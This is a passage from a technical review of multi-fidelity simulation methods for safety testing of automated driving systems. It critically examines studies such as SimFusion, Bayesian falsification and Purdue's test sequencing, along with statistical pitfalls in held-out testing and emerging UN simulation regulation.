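*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) comes closer to addressing noisy low-fidelity data. Falsification means looking for a case that breaks a stated safety requirement. The paper's search method links two or three simulators with Kennedy and O'Hagan's two-level formula. In each round, it picks the scenario and simulator expected to give the most information about where the worst case lies, relative to the computing effort of the run. In an earlier version, *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022), the researchers set the values for computing effort by hand. The newer version bases them on measured run times.

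In the motorway test, the two lower-fidelity simulators added errors to the positions and speeds of other cars, while the high-fidelity one supplied exact values. The errors did not average zero, and in the lowest-fidelity simulator speed readings were 0.5 too high on average. Compared with Bayesian optimisation in the high-fidelity simulator alone, the search with two simulators reduced the computation per confirmed failure by 26 percent, and the search with three reduced it by 18 percent. On a roundabout, where the simulators differed in how aggressively other drivers behaved, the reductions were 70 percent with two simulators and 61 percent with three. For merging traffic, the paper reports 2.7 percent with two and 58 percent with three. These figures are probably swapped, because the search with three made half its runs in the high-fidelity simulator, while the search with two made only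 8 percent there.

The motorway result can't show whether noise helped, because the low-fidelity simulators also had fewer cars and fewer updates per second, and the researchers never ran them without noise. About one in ten runs used the high-fidelity simulator, and the model learned part of the error from those runs. The combined search also had a drawback that the averages don't show. In all three driving tests, it found fewer real failures than the same number of runs in the high-fidelity simulator alone, though it used less computation for each failure.

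### Purdue's test sequencing

The Purdue group mentioned earlier had a different goal. Their method chooses tests that make the tester more certain whether a system meets its requirements, and it doesn't matter whether the answer is yes or no. If P is the probability that the system meets a requirement, the remaining uncertainty is its entropy:

H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The entropy H is 1 when the probability P is one half and 0 when the tester is sure. Each simulator has a cost and a probability that its result matches real performance. After every test, the method updates P using Bayes' rule, then picks the next test by weighing the expected drop in entropy against the cost.

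An example with invented numbers shows why several low-fidelity tests can be more useful than one high-fidelity test. Suppose P starts at 0.5 and a low-fidelity simulator gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. One pass raises P to 0.8, two raise it to 0.94 and three to 0.985, which brings the entropy down to 0.11. A single pass in a high-fidelity simulator that is right 95 percent of the time brings the entropy down only to 0.29. If one high-fidelity test takes more resources than three low-fidelity tests, the low-fidelity simulator looks like the better choice. But this arithmetic assumes that the low-fidelity simulator's errors are independent from one test to the next. If it repeats the same error, for example because it always renders pedestrians in full sunlight, three passes provide no more information than one.

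For the roundabout test described earlier, Seif and colleagues used the method on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with video from the Unity game engine. They calculated the cost of a test from the number of pixels, the layers needed to draw the weather, and whether the video needed added occlusion. Testing until the entropy fell below 0.01 cost 41 percent less, but their slides don't name the method they compared it with. For a looser target of 0.1, the report from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center gives more detail:

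| Choice of tests | Number of tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue's method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Highest fidelity only | 10 | 4.34 |
| Random | 12 | 3.07 |

That is 63 percent less than testing only at the highest fidelity and 48 percent less than picking tests at random. Low entropy means only that the tester is confident. The report gives no measurements to support the reliability it assumes for each simulator, and it doesn't compare the final verdicts with real performance. If the lower-fidelity simulators are less reliable than the tester thinks, the method still reaches its target just as quickly, but the answer may be wrong.

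### Why these gains cannot be ranked

Eighteen-fold sounds far better than 16.8 percent, but the two numbers measure different things.

| Method | Reported gain | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFBO-Drive | 16.8% | Average distance from the most dangerous scenario during the search | Bayesian optimisation at full fidelity |
| Backward algorithm | 56–95% | High-fidelity steps before a crash | Reinforcement learning at full fidelity |
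| SAVME | 18-fold | Failures found in a given time, after training | Random testing at full fidelity |
| Bayesian falsification (driving tests) | 3–70% | Cost of each confirmed failure | Bayesian optimisation at full fidelity |
| Purdue's sequencing | 41% | Cost of reaching a set level of confidence | Not stated |

A reported gain can depend more on the baseline than on the method. MFBO-Drive's gain rises from 16.8 to 36.7 percent if the baseline is random testing. SAVME's gain falls from 18-fold to about 4-fold if the baseline is a full-fidelity search that has learned equally well where failures lie, and to almost nothing if the tester then confirms every failure.

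The studies also measure computing effort differently. The figures for the backward algorithm exclude all low-fidelity steps, and SAVME's exclude training. Shahrooei and colleagues multiply the difference in run time by a measure of how similar the simulators' results are, so their figures don't reflect computing time alone. The studies count failures differently too. For example, Sorokin and colleagues count only failures that also occur in their high-fidelity simulator, whereas MFBO-Drive reports no failure count.

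The differences between simulators would distort a ranking of the methods even if all five studies had used the same measure. Changing the frame rate in MetaDrive saves at most five sixths of the time and usually doesn't change the score. Replacing DriveSim with a few equations saves nearly all the time but removes the sensors. A fair comparison would require running the methods on the same driving system and pair of simulators, with the same total budget for training, searching and confirming failures, which none of these studies does.

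### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

SAVME's test runs ended in a failure 74 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random testing. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the car would fail in traffic. SAVME had learned to pick dangerous scenarios, and random testing drew scenarios evenly from the whole range of each parameter, whereas real traffic is mostly uneventful.

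Comparing failure counts between two software versions can also mislead. Suppose the old version fails in a situation that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, and the new version fails only in one that occurs once in 10,000. If a search happens to run the first situation 200 times and the second 250 times, the count rises by a quarter even though the car now fails in a tenth as many encounters. The count partly depends on how easily the search finds the dangerous region and how long it stays there. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, note that searches based on reinforcement learning tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found. Two hundred failures may therefore be small variations on one fault.

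Importance sampling weights can't correct such a count, because they depend on the probability that each scenario was picked. Bayesian optimisation always runs the scenario with the best value of the acquisition function, so there is no such probability.

Adaptive stress testing calculates the probability of one exact sequence of events. In the earlier example, the most likely crash had a probability of about 0.001. The total probability of a crash is the sum over every sequence that ends in one, and the search is not designed to find them all. Koren and colleagues warn that starting from low-fidelity failures makes this problem worse, because it biases the search towards crashes that occur in both simulators and away from those that occur only in the high-fidelity one. A failure rate based on this search could therefore be much too low.

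A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret, because the dangerous scenarios may not exist, or the low-fidelity simulator may have shown them as safe and led the search away from them. A tester who needs a failure rate can use the search to find and fix faults, then sample new scenarios at the frequencies found in traffic and run them in the high-fidelity simulator.

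## Predicting when two simulators will agree

A low-fidelity run can replace a high-fidelity one only if both would lead to the same verdict. If testers could predict when the verdicts will match, they could run those scenarios in the low-fidelity simulator and the rest in the high-fidelity one. This prediction looks easier than the ones surrogate models make, because the model only has to predict whether more realism would change the verdict, not whether the car will crash.

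In *Generating a Multi-fidelity Simulation Model Estimating the Models’ Applicability with Machine Learning*, Hürten, Sieberg and Schramm (2022) simulated a car changing lanes to pass a slower one while a faster car approached from behind. They ran 1,505 combinations of speeds and distances with four models of the car's motion, from a moving point to a model with realistic tyres, roll and pitch. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, to predict when a simpler model would agree with the most detailed one on whether the lane change was acceptable.

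In 5,447 new runs, this method gave eight wrong verdicts and cut computing time by 72 percent, from 125 hours to 34. A stricter threshold reduced the wrong verdicts to one and the saving to 64 percent. Neither saving accounts for the time spent on training runs. At the same average speed, running the detailed model on the training combinations would take about 35 hours, which would reduce the 64 percent saving to at most 37 percent. The task was also fairly easy, because the manoeuvre was gentle and no version of the car had to detect anything with sensors.

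### How SimFusion chooses a simulator

SimFusion, the method of Sorokin and colleagues, applies the idea to complete simulators and builds it into a search for failures. They tested it on two driving systems:

| Scenario | Driving system | Low fidelity | High fidelity | Parameters | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | Autoware Mini | Autoware Mini's own simple simulator | CARLA | 3 | 3 hours |
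| Another car cuts in | Autoware Mini | Autoware Mini's own simple simulator | CARLA | 4 | 2.5 hours |
| Motorway lane change | FrenetiX | CommonRoad | BeamNG.tech | 10 | 6 hours |

Autoware Mini receives true positions in its own simulator but has to detect obstacles with lidar in CARLA. Its own simulator also uses the bicycle model.

The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of the relevant pair and labelled each "agree" or "disagree". They compared four kinds of classifier and kept the best-scoring one for each scenario type. For emergency braking, this was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the seven most similar training scenarios and returns the share on which the simulators agreed.

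The search uses a genetic algorithm with 10 to 20 scenarios in each generation. A scenario runs at low fidelity if the classifier estimates the probability of agreement to be above 0.8, and at high fidelity otherwise. For emergency braking, if all seven neighbours count equally, a scenario runs at low fidelity only if the simulators agreed on at least six of them. To select the next generation, the algorithm compares scores from the two simulators directly, so a low-fidelity score that makes a dangerous scenario look too safe can remove it from the search. Low-fidelity failures count only if they recur at high fidelity.

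### What the paired runs show

Of the two agreement rates given earlier, 78.5 percent is for Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX. A footnote in the paper also treats the low-fidelity verdict as a prediction of the high-fidelity one. It gives the precision for failures, which is the share of low-fidelity failures that are real, and the recall, which is the share of high-fidelity failures that the low-fidelity simulator shows. With the matching figures for passes, these determine how often each combination of verdicts occurred:

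| System named in the footnote | Both pass | Both fail | Spurious failure | Missed failure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini | 60.5% | 1.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% | 62.2% |
| FrenetiX | 76.8% | 1.7% | 16.6% | 5.0% | 78.5% |

The table has the same agreement rates as the main text but assigns them to the opposite systems, so the paper has probably swapped the names in one place. The table also shows more spurious failures than missed ones, whereas according to the text, missed failures are much more common. Swapping precision and recall would remove this second contradiction, but which version is right can't be determined from the published figures.

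Either way, about three quarters or more of the low-fidelity failures were spurious, and the low-fidelity simulators missed about three quarters or more of the high-fidelity failures. They were therefore mainly useful for identifying safe scenarios, and even then, 6 to 29 percent of their passes were wrong, depending on the system and the version.

### Confirmed failures

Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a search that used a surrogate model trained on high-fidelity results. The surrogate predicts a scenario's safety score with a margin of error. If the whole range within that margin falls on one side of the pass/fail threshold, the search accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it runs the high-fidelity simulator. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures over six searches, all with the same time limit for a given scenario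 type.

| Scenario | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Across the three scenario types, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity search and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. Emergency braking dominates these averages because it has the most failures. SimFusion found 3.2 times as many failures as the high-fidelity search in emergency braking, 1.4 times as many in the cut-in and 2.7 times as many in the lane change.

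The paper describes all the differences as statistically significant, but its own counts don't support this for the lane change. The six SimFusion searches found between 37 and 48 failures, and the six surrogate searches between 16 and 56. When each SimFusion search is paired with each surrogate search, SimFusion found more failures in 19 of the 36 pairs, fewer in 15 and the same number in two, which is close to an even split. For the cut-in, SimFusion found more failures than the high-fidelity search in 30 of 36 pairs, but the rank-sum test that the paper uses gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The emergency-braking results are clearly significant.

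Most of the gain came from a higher share of scenarios that led to a confirmed failure, rather than from running more scenarios within the time limit. In the cut-in searches, SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than the high-fidelity search (305 versus 320), but 58 percent of them led to a confirmed failure, compared with 40 percent for the high-fidelity search. For emergency braking, it ran 14 percent more scenarios, and the share with a confirmed failure rose from 21 to 60 percent. The lane change was the only case where extra runs contributed about as much as the higher failure rate.

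The failures SimFusion found were also more varied by one measure. The researchers grouped failures by features such as speed and closest distance, and for emergency braking SimFusion covered 94 percent of the groups, compared with 60 percent for high-fidelity simulation alone. But SimFusion's failures were spread much less evenly over those groups, so many of the 247 were probably variations on a few faults.

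### Why a high F1 score is not enough

The paper measures its classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper doesn't say which answer counts as positive, but the figures fit "agree". Precision is then the share of "agree" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real agreements that the classifier recognises. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, explain that the baseline to beat on this score is a classifier that always gives the positive answer. If the simulators agree on a share p of scenarios, that classifier has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

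F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.88 at 78.5 percent agreement and 0.77 at 62.3 percent. All three of SimFusion's classifiers scored slightly lower in cross-validation.

That does not mean they had learned nothing. For emergency braking, the classifier had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.97. Out of 1,000 scenarios, 785 are agreements, and it recognises about 761 of them. At a precision of 0.79, it must answer "agree" about 964 times in total, so it also gives that answer for about 202 of the 215 disagreements. It catches only 13, or 6 percent. The same arithmetic gives a very different picture for the lane change:

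| Scenario | F1 of classifier | F1 of always answering "agree" | Agreements recognised | Disagreements caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 0.87 | 0.88 | 97% | about 6% |
| Cut-in | 0.86 | 0.88 | 93% | about 15% |
| Lane change | 0.75 | 0.77 | 76% | about 56% |

The classifier with the lowest F1 is the best at telling the two cases apart. (The first two rows assume that both Autoware Mini scenarios have the pooled agreement rate, since the paper doesn't give separate ones. If the researchers had balanced the two classes before testing, the score to beat would be 0.67, but they don't report doing so.)

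Choosing a classifier by F1 can therefore favour one that predicts agreement too often. According to *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), a classifier with no information maximizes its F1 by labelling every case positive. For the cut-in, the researchers rejected a nearest-neighbour classifier with an F1 of 0.81. By the arithmetic above, it would have detected about 39 percent of disagreements, compared with 15 percent for the one they chose.

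They also checked the classifiers during the search by running sampled scenarios in whichever simulator had not yet run them. For emergency braking, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with recall dropping from 0.97 to 0.72 and precision from 0.79 to 0.76. The threshold of 0.8 may explain much of the drop in recall, because it makes "agree" predictions rarer. It should also make those predictions more reliable, but precision did not rise, probably because the search moves towards dangerous scenarios, where the simulators disagree more often. For the lane change, F1 stayed at about 0.75. The paper describes a sample of ten scenarios per configuration, but no fraction with a denominator of ten or less rounds to 0.76, so the sample must have been larger or the figures must be averages.

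The earlier *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) offers better evidence that agreement is predictable. It ran three lane-keeping networks in pairs of simulators to find roads on which a network fails in both. Half of the searches that supplied its classifiers' training data looked for disagreements, so the data contained almost equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. The best classifier scored between 0.74 and 0.83, against a baseline of about 0.67. On a map of roads arranged by curvature and number of turns, the predicted disagreements lay between the passing and failing roads. This fits the expectation that simulators disagree most when a result is close to the pass/fail threshold.

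The MultiSim method discards a road if the predicted chance that the simulators disagree is above 0.7. For the three networks, this raised the average number of failures that also occurred in a third simulator from 23.0 to 25.3, from 15.5 to 15.8 and from 4.1 to 8.3. The reported average gain of 38 percent therefore comes almost entirely from the third network. Discarding disagreements makes sense if the aim is to find failures that don't depend on the simulator. But a tester who trusts one simulator more than the other would lose the failures that only the trusted one reveals, which is why SimFusion uses the high-fidelity simulator for scenarios where it predicts disagreement.

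### Choosing the simulator at random

A classifier with a higher F1 can be less useful to SimFusion. One that always predicted "agree" would have an F1 of 0.88, but every scenario would run at low fidelity, and the low-fidelity search found 17 confirmed failures for emergency braking and none for the cut-in. One that always predicted "disagree" would have an F1 of zero, but every scenario would run at high fidelity, and the searches would find 76 failures for emergency braking and 129 for the cut-in.

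A better guide is the earlier test in which Sorokin and colleagues chose the simulator at random and changed nothing else. Over six searches, SimFusion found 17 percent more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22 percent more for FrenetiX, and the paper reports both differences as significant. This test compares the number of confirmed failures found in a given time, which is what the tester wants to increase, and an imbalance between agreements and disagreements cannot inflate the result.

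Most of the improvement came from mixing the simulators at all, so the results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the learned choice explains the gains. For the lane change, SimFusion's 22 percent advantage over random choice implies that random choice found about 36 failures, compared with 44 for SimFusion and 16 for high fidelity alone. Random choice therefore achieved about 70 percent of the gain, and the figure for the two Autoware Mini scenarios together is similar. The researchers suggest that mixing might keep the search from getting stuck because each simulator leads it through the scenarios differently, but they did not test this explanation separately.

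The remaining 17 and 22 percent may come only partly from selecting the scenarios that need high fidelity. SimFusion ran 59 percent of its emergency-braking scenarios at high fidelity, 72 percent of its cut-ins and 46 percent of its lane changes. The paper doesn't give the shares for the random version. If that version split its runs evenly between low and high fidelity, its mix differed from SimFusion's in the Autoware Mini tests. Using SimFusion's shares in the random version would remove this difference.

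### Failures that the search passed over

SimFusion never reruns a scenario that passes at low fidelity, so wrongly predicting that the simulators will agree can leave a real failure undetected. The researchers reran a sample of these scenarios in the high-fidelity simulators, and 20 percent of the emergency braking scenarios and 16 percent of the lane change scenarios failed.

These rates are high for scenarios that the method treats as safe. But they are well below the confirmed failure rates across all SimFusion's scenarios, which were 60 percent for emergency braking and 37 percent for the lane change. The classifier and the low-fidelity verdict together separated safer scenarios from more dangerous ones.

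Each emergency-braking search ran about 170 scenarios at low fidelity. If nearly all of them passed, a missed-failure rate of 20 percent means about 34 missed failures per search, in addition to the 247 found. For the lane change, the same calculation gives about ten missed failures, in addition to the 44 found. A developer looking for faults to fix might accept this, especially if the missed failures resemble ones already found, but one trying to show that a region of scenarios is safe could not rely on the low-fidelity passes. Raising the threshold would send more scenarios to the high-fidelity simulator and should reduce the misses, but it would slow the search somewhat.

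### The cost of training and confirmation

Across all 18 searches, SimFusion made 3,085 high-fidelity runs, 31 percent fewer than the 4,500 made by the high-fidelity searches. The reduction falls to 18 percent when the 592 high-fidelity runs that supplied the training data are included. Both methods used their full time limits, so SimFusion did not reduce total time.

The count also leaves out confirmation runs. In the six emergency-braking searches, SimFusion found 1,481 confirmed failures but made only 1,447 high-fidelity runs, so at least 34 of the failures must have appeared first at low fidelity and needed another run to confirm them.

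Time per failure is a more useful measure. For emergency braking, SimFusion's search took 44 seconds per confirmed failure, or 62 seconds when the 7.4 hours spent collecting paired training data are spread over six searches. The paper gives 99 seconds for the surrogate model, including training. That figure implies about nine hours of training, although the surrogate needs only the high-fidelity half of the paired data. Counting only those runs, which took about 4.8 hours, would lower its time to roughly 83 seconds per failure, still more than SimFusion's.

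The number of searches that share the training data matters more:

| Method, emergency braking | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|
| High fidelity only, no training | 142 s |
| SimFusion, one search | 152 s |
| SimFusion, two searches | 98 s |
| SimFusion, six searches | 62 s |

For a single search, a tester would do slightly better to skip the training and use the high-fidelity simulator throughout. SimFusion is the better choice from the second search onwards, provided that the classifier still applies. All six searches tested the same version of Autoware Mini. An update to its obstacle detection could change which scenarios the simulators agree on, and the developer would then have to collect at least some of the paired runs again.

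## Measuring accuracy on held-out tests, and what transfer assumes

Sorokin and colleagues' emergency-braking classifier did worse during the search than in cross-validation. A sound held-out test should reveal such a drop before anyone relies on the method.

### Designing the test

The test results have to come from the platform the claim is about. CARLA runs can test a model that predicts CARLA results, but a claim about a real car needs real drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even physical tests on a scaled-down car don't by themselves establish how a full-size car behaves.

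The measured accuracy also depends on how the tester splits the data. A random split usually puts near copies of the same scenario in both the training and test sets. If a pedestrian steps out at 4.0 seconds in a training scenario and at 4.1 seconds in a test scenario, the model can do well on the second by repeating the result of the first. Holding back whole families of scenarios, such as every roundabout or every scene with a parked van, tests the method on situations that are new to it. A random split is fair only if the developer will never use the method outside the families in the training data.

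This mistake is easy to make with video. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) matched 2,126 real images from KITTI with images from Virtual KITTI 2, a synthetic copy of five of its drives. The paper reports splitting the pairs "by scene" into 1,701 for calibration and 425 for testing, which is 80 and 20 percent to the nearest image. But no single drive has 425 images, and even the two shortest, with 233 and 270, total more than that, so the split probably cut through individual drives. Neighbouring images are a tenth of a second apart, so some test images may be almost identical to calibration images.

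Tuning on the test set also inflates the score. If a tester tries 20 versions of a model on the same 100 tests, and each has a true accuracy of 90 percent, the best will score about 95 percent by luck, assuming their errors are unrelated. The tester should choose a version using separate data and then run the final test once.

A fair test also compares the method with a high-fidelity baseline that uses the same total computing time. Suppose the method uses 200 paired runs, 2,000 more low-fidelity runs and 100 more high-fidelity runs. That includes 300 high-fidelity runs, but a baseline with only those 300 would use far less computing time. The table uses the run times given earlier for two pairs of simulators.

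| Low- and high-fidelity run times | Total time for the method | High-fidelity runs the baseline should get |
|---|---|---|
| 16 s and 30 s (Autoware Mini, emergency braking) | 12.3 hours | 1,473 |
| 14 s and 182 s (FrenetiX, *MultiDrive*) | 23.7 hours | 469 |

With the first pair, the method has to beat a baseline that uses almost five times as many high-fidelity runs. The held-out runs don't affect this comparison because the method and the baseline both need them, but they add to the total amount of simulation the project needs.

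### When nearly every test passes

Accuracy, the share of verdicts a method predicts correctly, is not very informative when failures are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 held-out scenarios fail, and three models are each 95 percent accurate, including one that always predicts "pass".

| Model | Real failures found | Spurious failures | Accuracy | Recall of failures | Predicted failure rate |
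|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious | 40 | 40 | 95% | 80% | 8% |
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 95% | 50% | 5% |

A tester looking for faults should prefer the cautious model, which misses only ten failures. The balanced model gets the failure rate exactly right only because its 25 missed failures cancel out its 25 spurious ones, which might not happen in another set of scenarios.

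Recall is hard to measure because it depends on how many failures are among the scenarios the model predicted would pass. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 scenarios, and high-fidelity runs confirm 400 failures. The tester reruns 300 random scenarios from the 9,500 predicted passes, and none fails. By the same reasoning as for miles without a death, up to about 1 percent of the predicted passes, or 95 scenarios, could be failures. Recall is therefore between 81 and 100 percent. With only 100 reruns, it could be as low as 58 percent.

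Many models predict a probability of failure instead of a pass/fail result. Such a model is well calibrated if about 10 percent of the scenarios with a predicted failure probability of 10 percent actually fail, and likewise for other probabilities. The lowest probabilities need the closest check because testers take no further action on those scenarios. If a model gives 800 scenarios an average failure probability of 1 percent, about eight should fail, and 20 failures would mean the model is overconfident. For a Gaussian process that predicts a distance, the tester can count how often the 95 percent interval contains the high-fidelity result, particularly near the pass/fail threshold.

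Calibration is not enough either, because a model that assigns every scenario a 5 percent chance of failure is perfectly calibrated in this example but does not distinguish dangerous scenarios from safe ones.

When the aim is to estimate a failure rate, the relevant measure is the error in that rate. The number of held-out tests limits how precisely a tester can check it. Fifty failures in 1,000 random tests give a rate of 5 percent, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points, so a tester can't rule out a prediction of 4 or 6 percent.

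### How many tests are enough

If a method gets a share p of n independent tests right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 84 to 96 percent.

Comparing two methods takes many more tests. The usual formula for the number of tests per method is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

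Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For accuracies of 90 and 94 percent, the result is

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0564) / 0.0016 ≈ 720

Two separate test sets of this size would need 1,440 high-fidelity runs, or 12 hours at 30 seconds a run. If the tester scores both methods on the same scenarios, 720 runs are enough even when their errors are unrelated. Both methods tend to make errors on the same scenarios, which reduces the number further. If exactly one method is right in 8 percent of scenarios (6 percent for the better method and 2 percent for the other), about 390 runs are enough, or a little over three hours.

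At a failure rate of 5 percent, those 390 runs would contain only about 20 failures. A method that found 16 of them would have a recall of 80 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 18 points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 62 failures, or around 1,230 random tests. A tester can reach that margin with fewer tests by running more of the scenarios that look dangerous, as long as the calculation gives those results less weight.

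All these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose 100 tests consist of ten families of ten similar scenarios each, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The tests then carry as much information as about 18 independent ones, since 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18. The margin around 90 percent accuracy grows from 6 points to about 14. Adding more families would help much more than adding scenarios to the existing ones.

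### What transfer assumes

A good score on held-out tests carries over to new scenarios only under certain conditions.

For the measured accuracy to transfer, the new scenarios need to have the same distribution as the test scenarios. *Sim2Val* makes the same assumption when it estimates averages. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of the failures that happen by day and 40 percent of those at night. If a tenth of the failures in the test set happen at night, its recall is 85 percent. If half of the failures in service happen at night, recall drops to 65 percent. To check whether the distributions match, a tester can train a simple classifier to distinguish test scenarios from recorded traffic. If it does much better than guessing, the two sets differ, and the parameters it uses show how. Weighting the results can correct the proportions but can't make up for a kind of scenario that is missing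 from the test set.

The data also need to include dangerous regions. If low sun affects one scenario in 500, a random test set of 300 has a 55 percent chance of including none. Testers can list known hazards and count the high-fidelity runs that contain each one. The list should go beyond the low-fidelity simulator's parameters. A simulator that doesn't model the sun gives the same result at noon and at dusk. A test could therefore cover that simulator's entire parameter range and still miss the evening hours when most of the CARLA collisions happened in the study by Winkelmann and colleagues.

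Transfer also assumes that the relation between the platforms is stable. A correction learned on straight roads may be wrong on bends, where simple vehicle models are least accurate. To check for this, the tester can fit the method to all scenario families but one, predict the results for the family left out, and repeat for every family. Errors that are much larger in some families, or always in the same direction, are a sign that the relation changes.

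Some errors will remain even if the relation is stable, because the same scenario can end differently from run to run. If a scenario fails in one run out of five, even the best prediction is wrong 20 percent of the time. Repeating some scenarios on the target platform shows how much of a method's error comes from this variation.

Finally, the results have to come from the same software version. After an update, the developer can repeat a random sample of paired runs and compare the agreement rate with the old one. If the old rate was 80 percent and the developer knows it precisely, about 140 paired runs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 70 percent. At 46 seconds a pair, that takes less than two hours. The sample could miss a smaller change or one that affects only a rare kind of scenario.

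### Fidelity for a particular driving system

Besides comparing test results, researchers have tried to measure whether simulated sensor data are realistic enough for the particular system under test. A network may respond differently to two images that look the same to a person, so visual realism isn't a reliable guide.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) proposes a measure called safety-aware fidelity. A synthetic image has it if the perception system detects and misses the same safety-relevant objects in it as in a real image of the same scene. Missing a nearby car in both images counts as a match, because the simulated test reveals the real fault. A distant pedestrian who is in no danger doesn't count. The simulation hides a failure if the system misses a relevant object only in the real image, and produces a spurious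 failure if the system misses one only in the synthetic image.

The researchers tested three object detectors on 90 KITTI images and three synthetic versions of each. One version had the visual style of CARLA, and an image generator made the other two from the outlines or the depth of the real scene. For simplicity, they treated small objects as irrelevant to safety. They also tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness. The table shows the total number of mismatches, both missed and spurious, with the best combination for each case.

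| Detector | CARLA style | Made from outlines | Made from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 | 216 | 230 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 | 475 | 592 |
| SSD300 | 105 | 107 | 240 |

For SSD300, images made from outlines were nearly as faithful as CARLA-style images, but for the other two detectors they produced more than twice as many mismatches. The best settings for CARLA-style images also differed, with FCOS doing best when contrast was raised by 20 percent and SSD300 when it was lowered by 20 percent. These results don't justify calling a simulator realistic for detectors in general.

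It is less clear how much tuning improves the results. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings and counted the mismatches on the same 90 images, leaving a test on separate data to future work. They report results for the best and worst of the 125 combinations but not for the unadjusted images. Even the best result in the table is more than one mismatch per image.

Two images can also lead to the same output for different reasons. A steering network might turn left in the real image because of a pedestrian and in the synthetic one because of a road sign. The simulated test would then give the right answer, but might not if the sign moved. Safaei and colleagues try to detect this with a measure called decisive feature fidelity. For each image, an algorithm looks for the smallest change that would alter the network's output and marks the pixels involved. The method averages these marks over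 a 16-by-16 grid and calculates the mean squared difference between the real and synthetic grids. A small difference suggests that the network relied on the same parts of the scene in both images.

The decisive-feature difference was measured for three networks, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. On the test images, its correlation with output agreement was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines, so similar outputs did not reliably indicate similar reasons. In one image pair, adjusting the image generator to match the drivable-area output cut the output error by 74 percent but increased the decisive-feature difference by 16 percent. The average results were more modest. Tuning the generator with the new measure reduced the difference by 0.064 for steering but only 0.008 for lane lines, where one calibration pair in ten differed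 by more than 0.58.

A follow-up with fewer image pairs did not reproduce that improvement. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) retrained ten image generators and tested them on 96 image pairs. None of the nine tuned generators had a significantly smaller decisive-feature difference than the untuned one. The tuning method and the test had both changed, so the reason for the different result is uncertain. A small improvement could also have gone undetected with only 96 pairs.

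The weak correlation recurred on 60 pairs from two drives that the generators had not trained on, and was between −0.07 and −0.02 for the three networks. In the follow-up, one generator's images looked the least like their targets, but the drivable areas predicted from them overlapped with the real ones by 58 percent, compared with 38 percent for the generator whose images looked best.

A weak correlation does not prove that the new measure is useful, since a noisy measure would also correlate weakly with everything else. When the researchers used a second method to find the decisive pixels, the generator rankings were consistent with those from the first method only for drivable area. The measure did detect a false cue that the researchers had planted and that output agreement had missed. But neither study tests whether a small decisive-feature difference predicts agreement in a full drive.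 The measure can point engineers to suspicious image pairs, but it can't replace held-out test results.

### Standards and regulation

The main international rules on this subject are new. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 covers approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* already described it as adopted in November 2026, but the objection period runs until the end of January 2027. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, contains similar requirements for countries with other certification systems. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on its draft.

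Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring of vehicles in use than on a list of tests to pass, according to the UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes how authorities would assess whether simulation evidence is suitable and could ask for audits or further tests. An amendment proposed in June, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain (the simulators, models and software behind a result).

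The draft sets no minimum level of fidelity, as London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, points out. The quality of a simulation has to be proportionate to the risk, and manufacturers have to document error estimates and explain differences between simulated and real results. London sees legitimate uses for low-fidelity simulation but recommends the most accurate simulation possible for high-stakes decisions. (London works for rFpro, which sells detailed simulators.)

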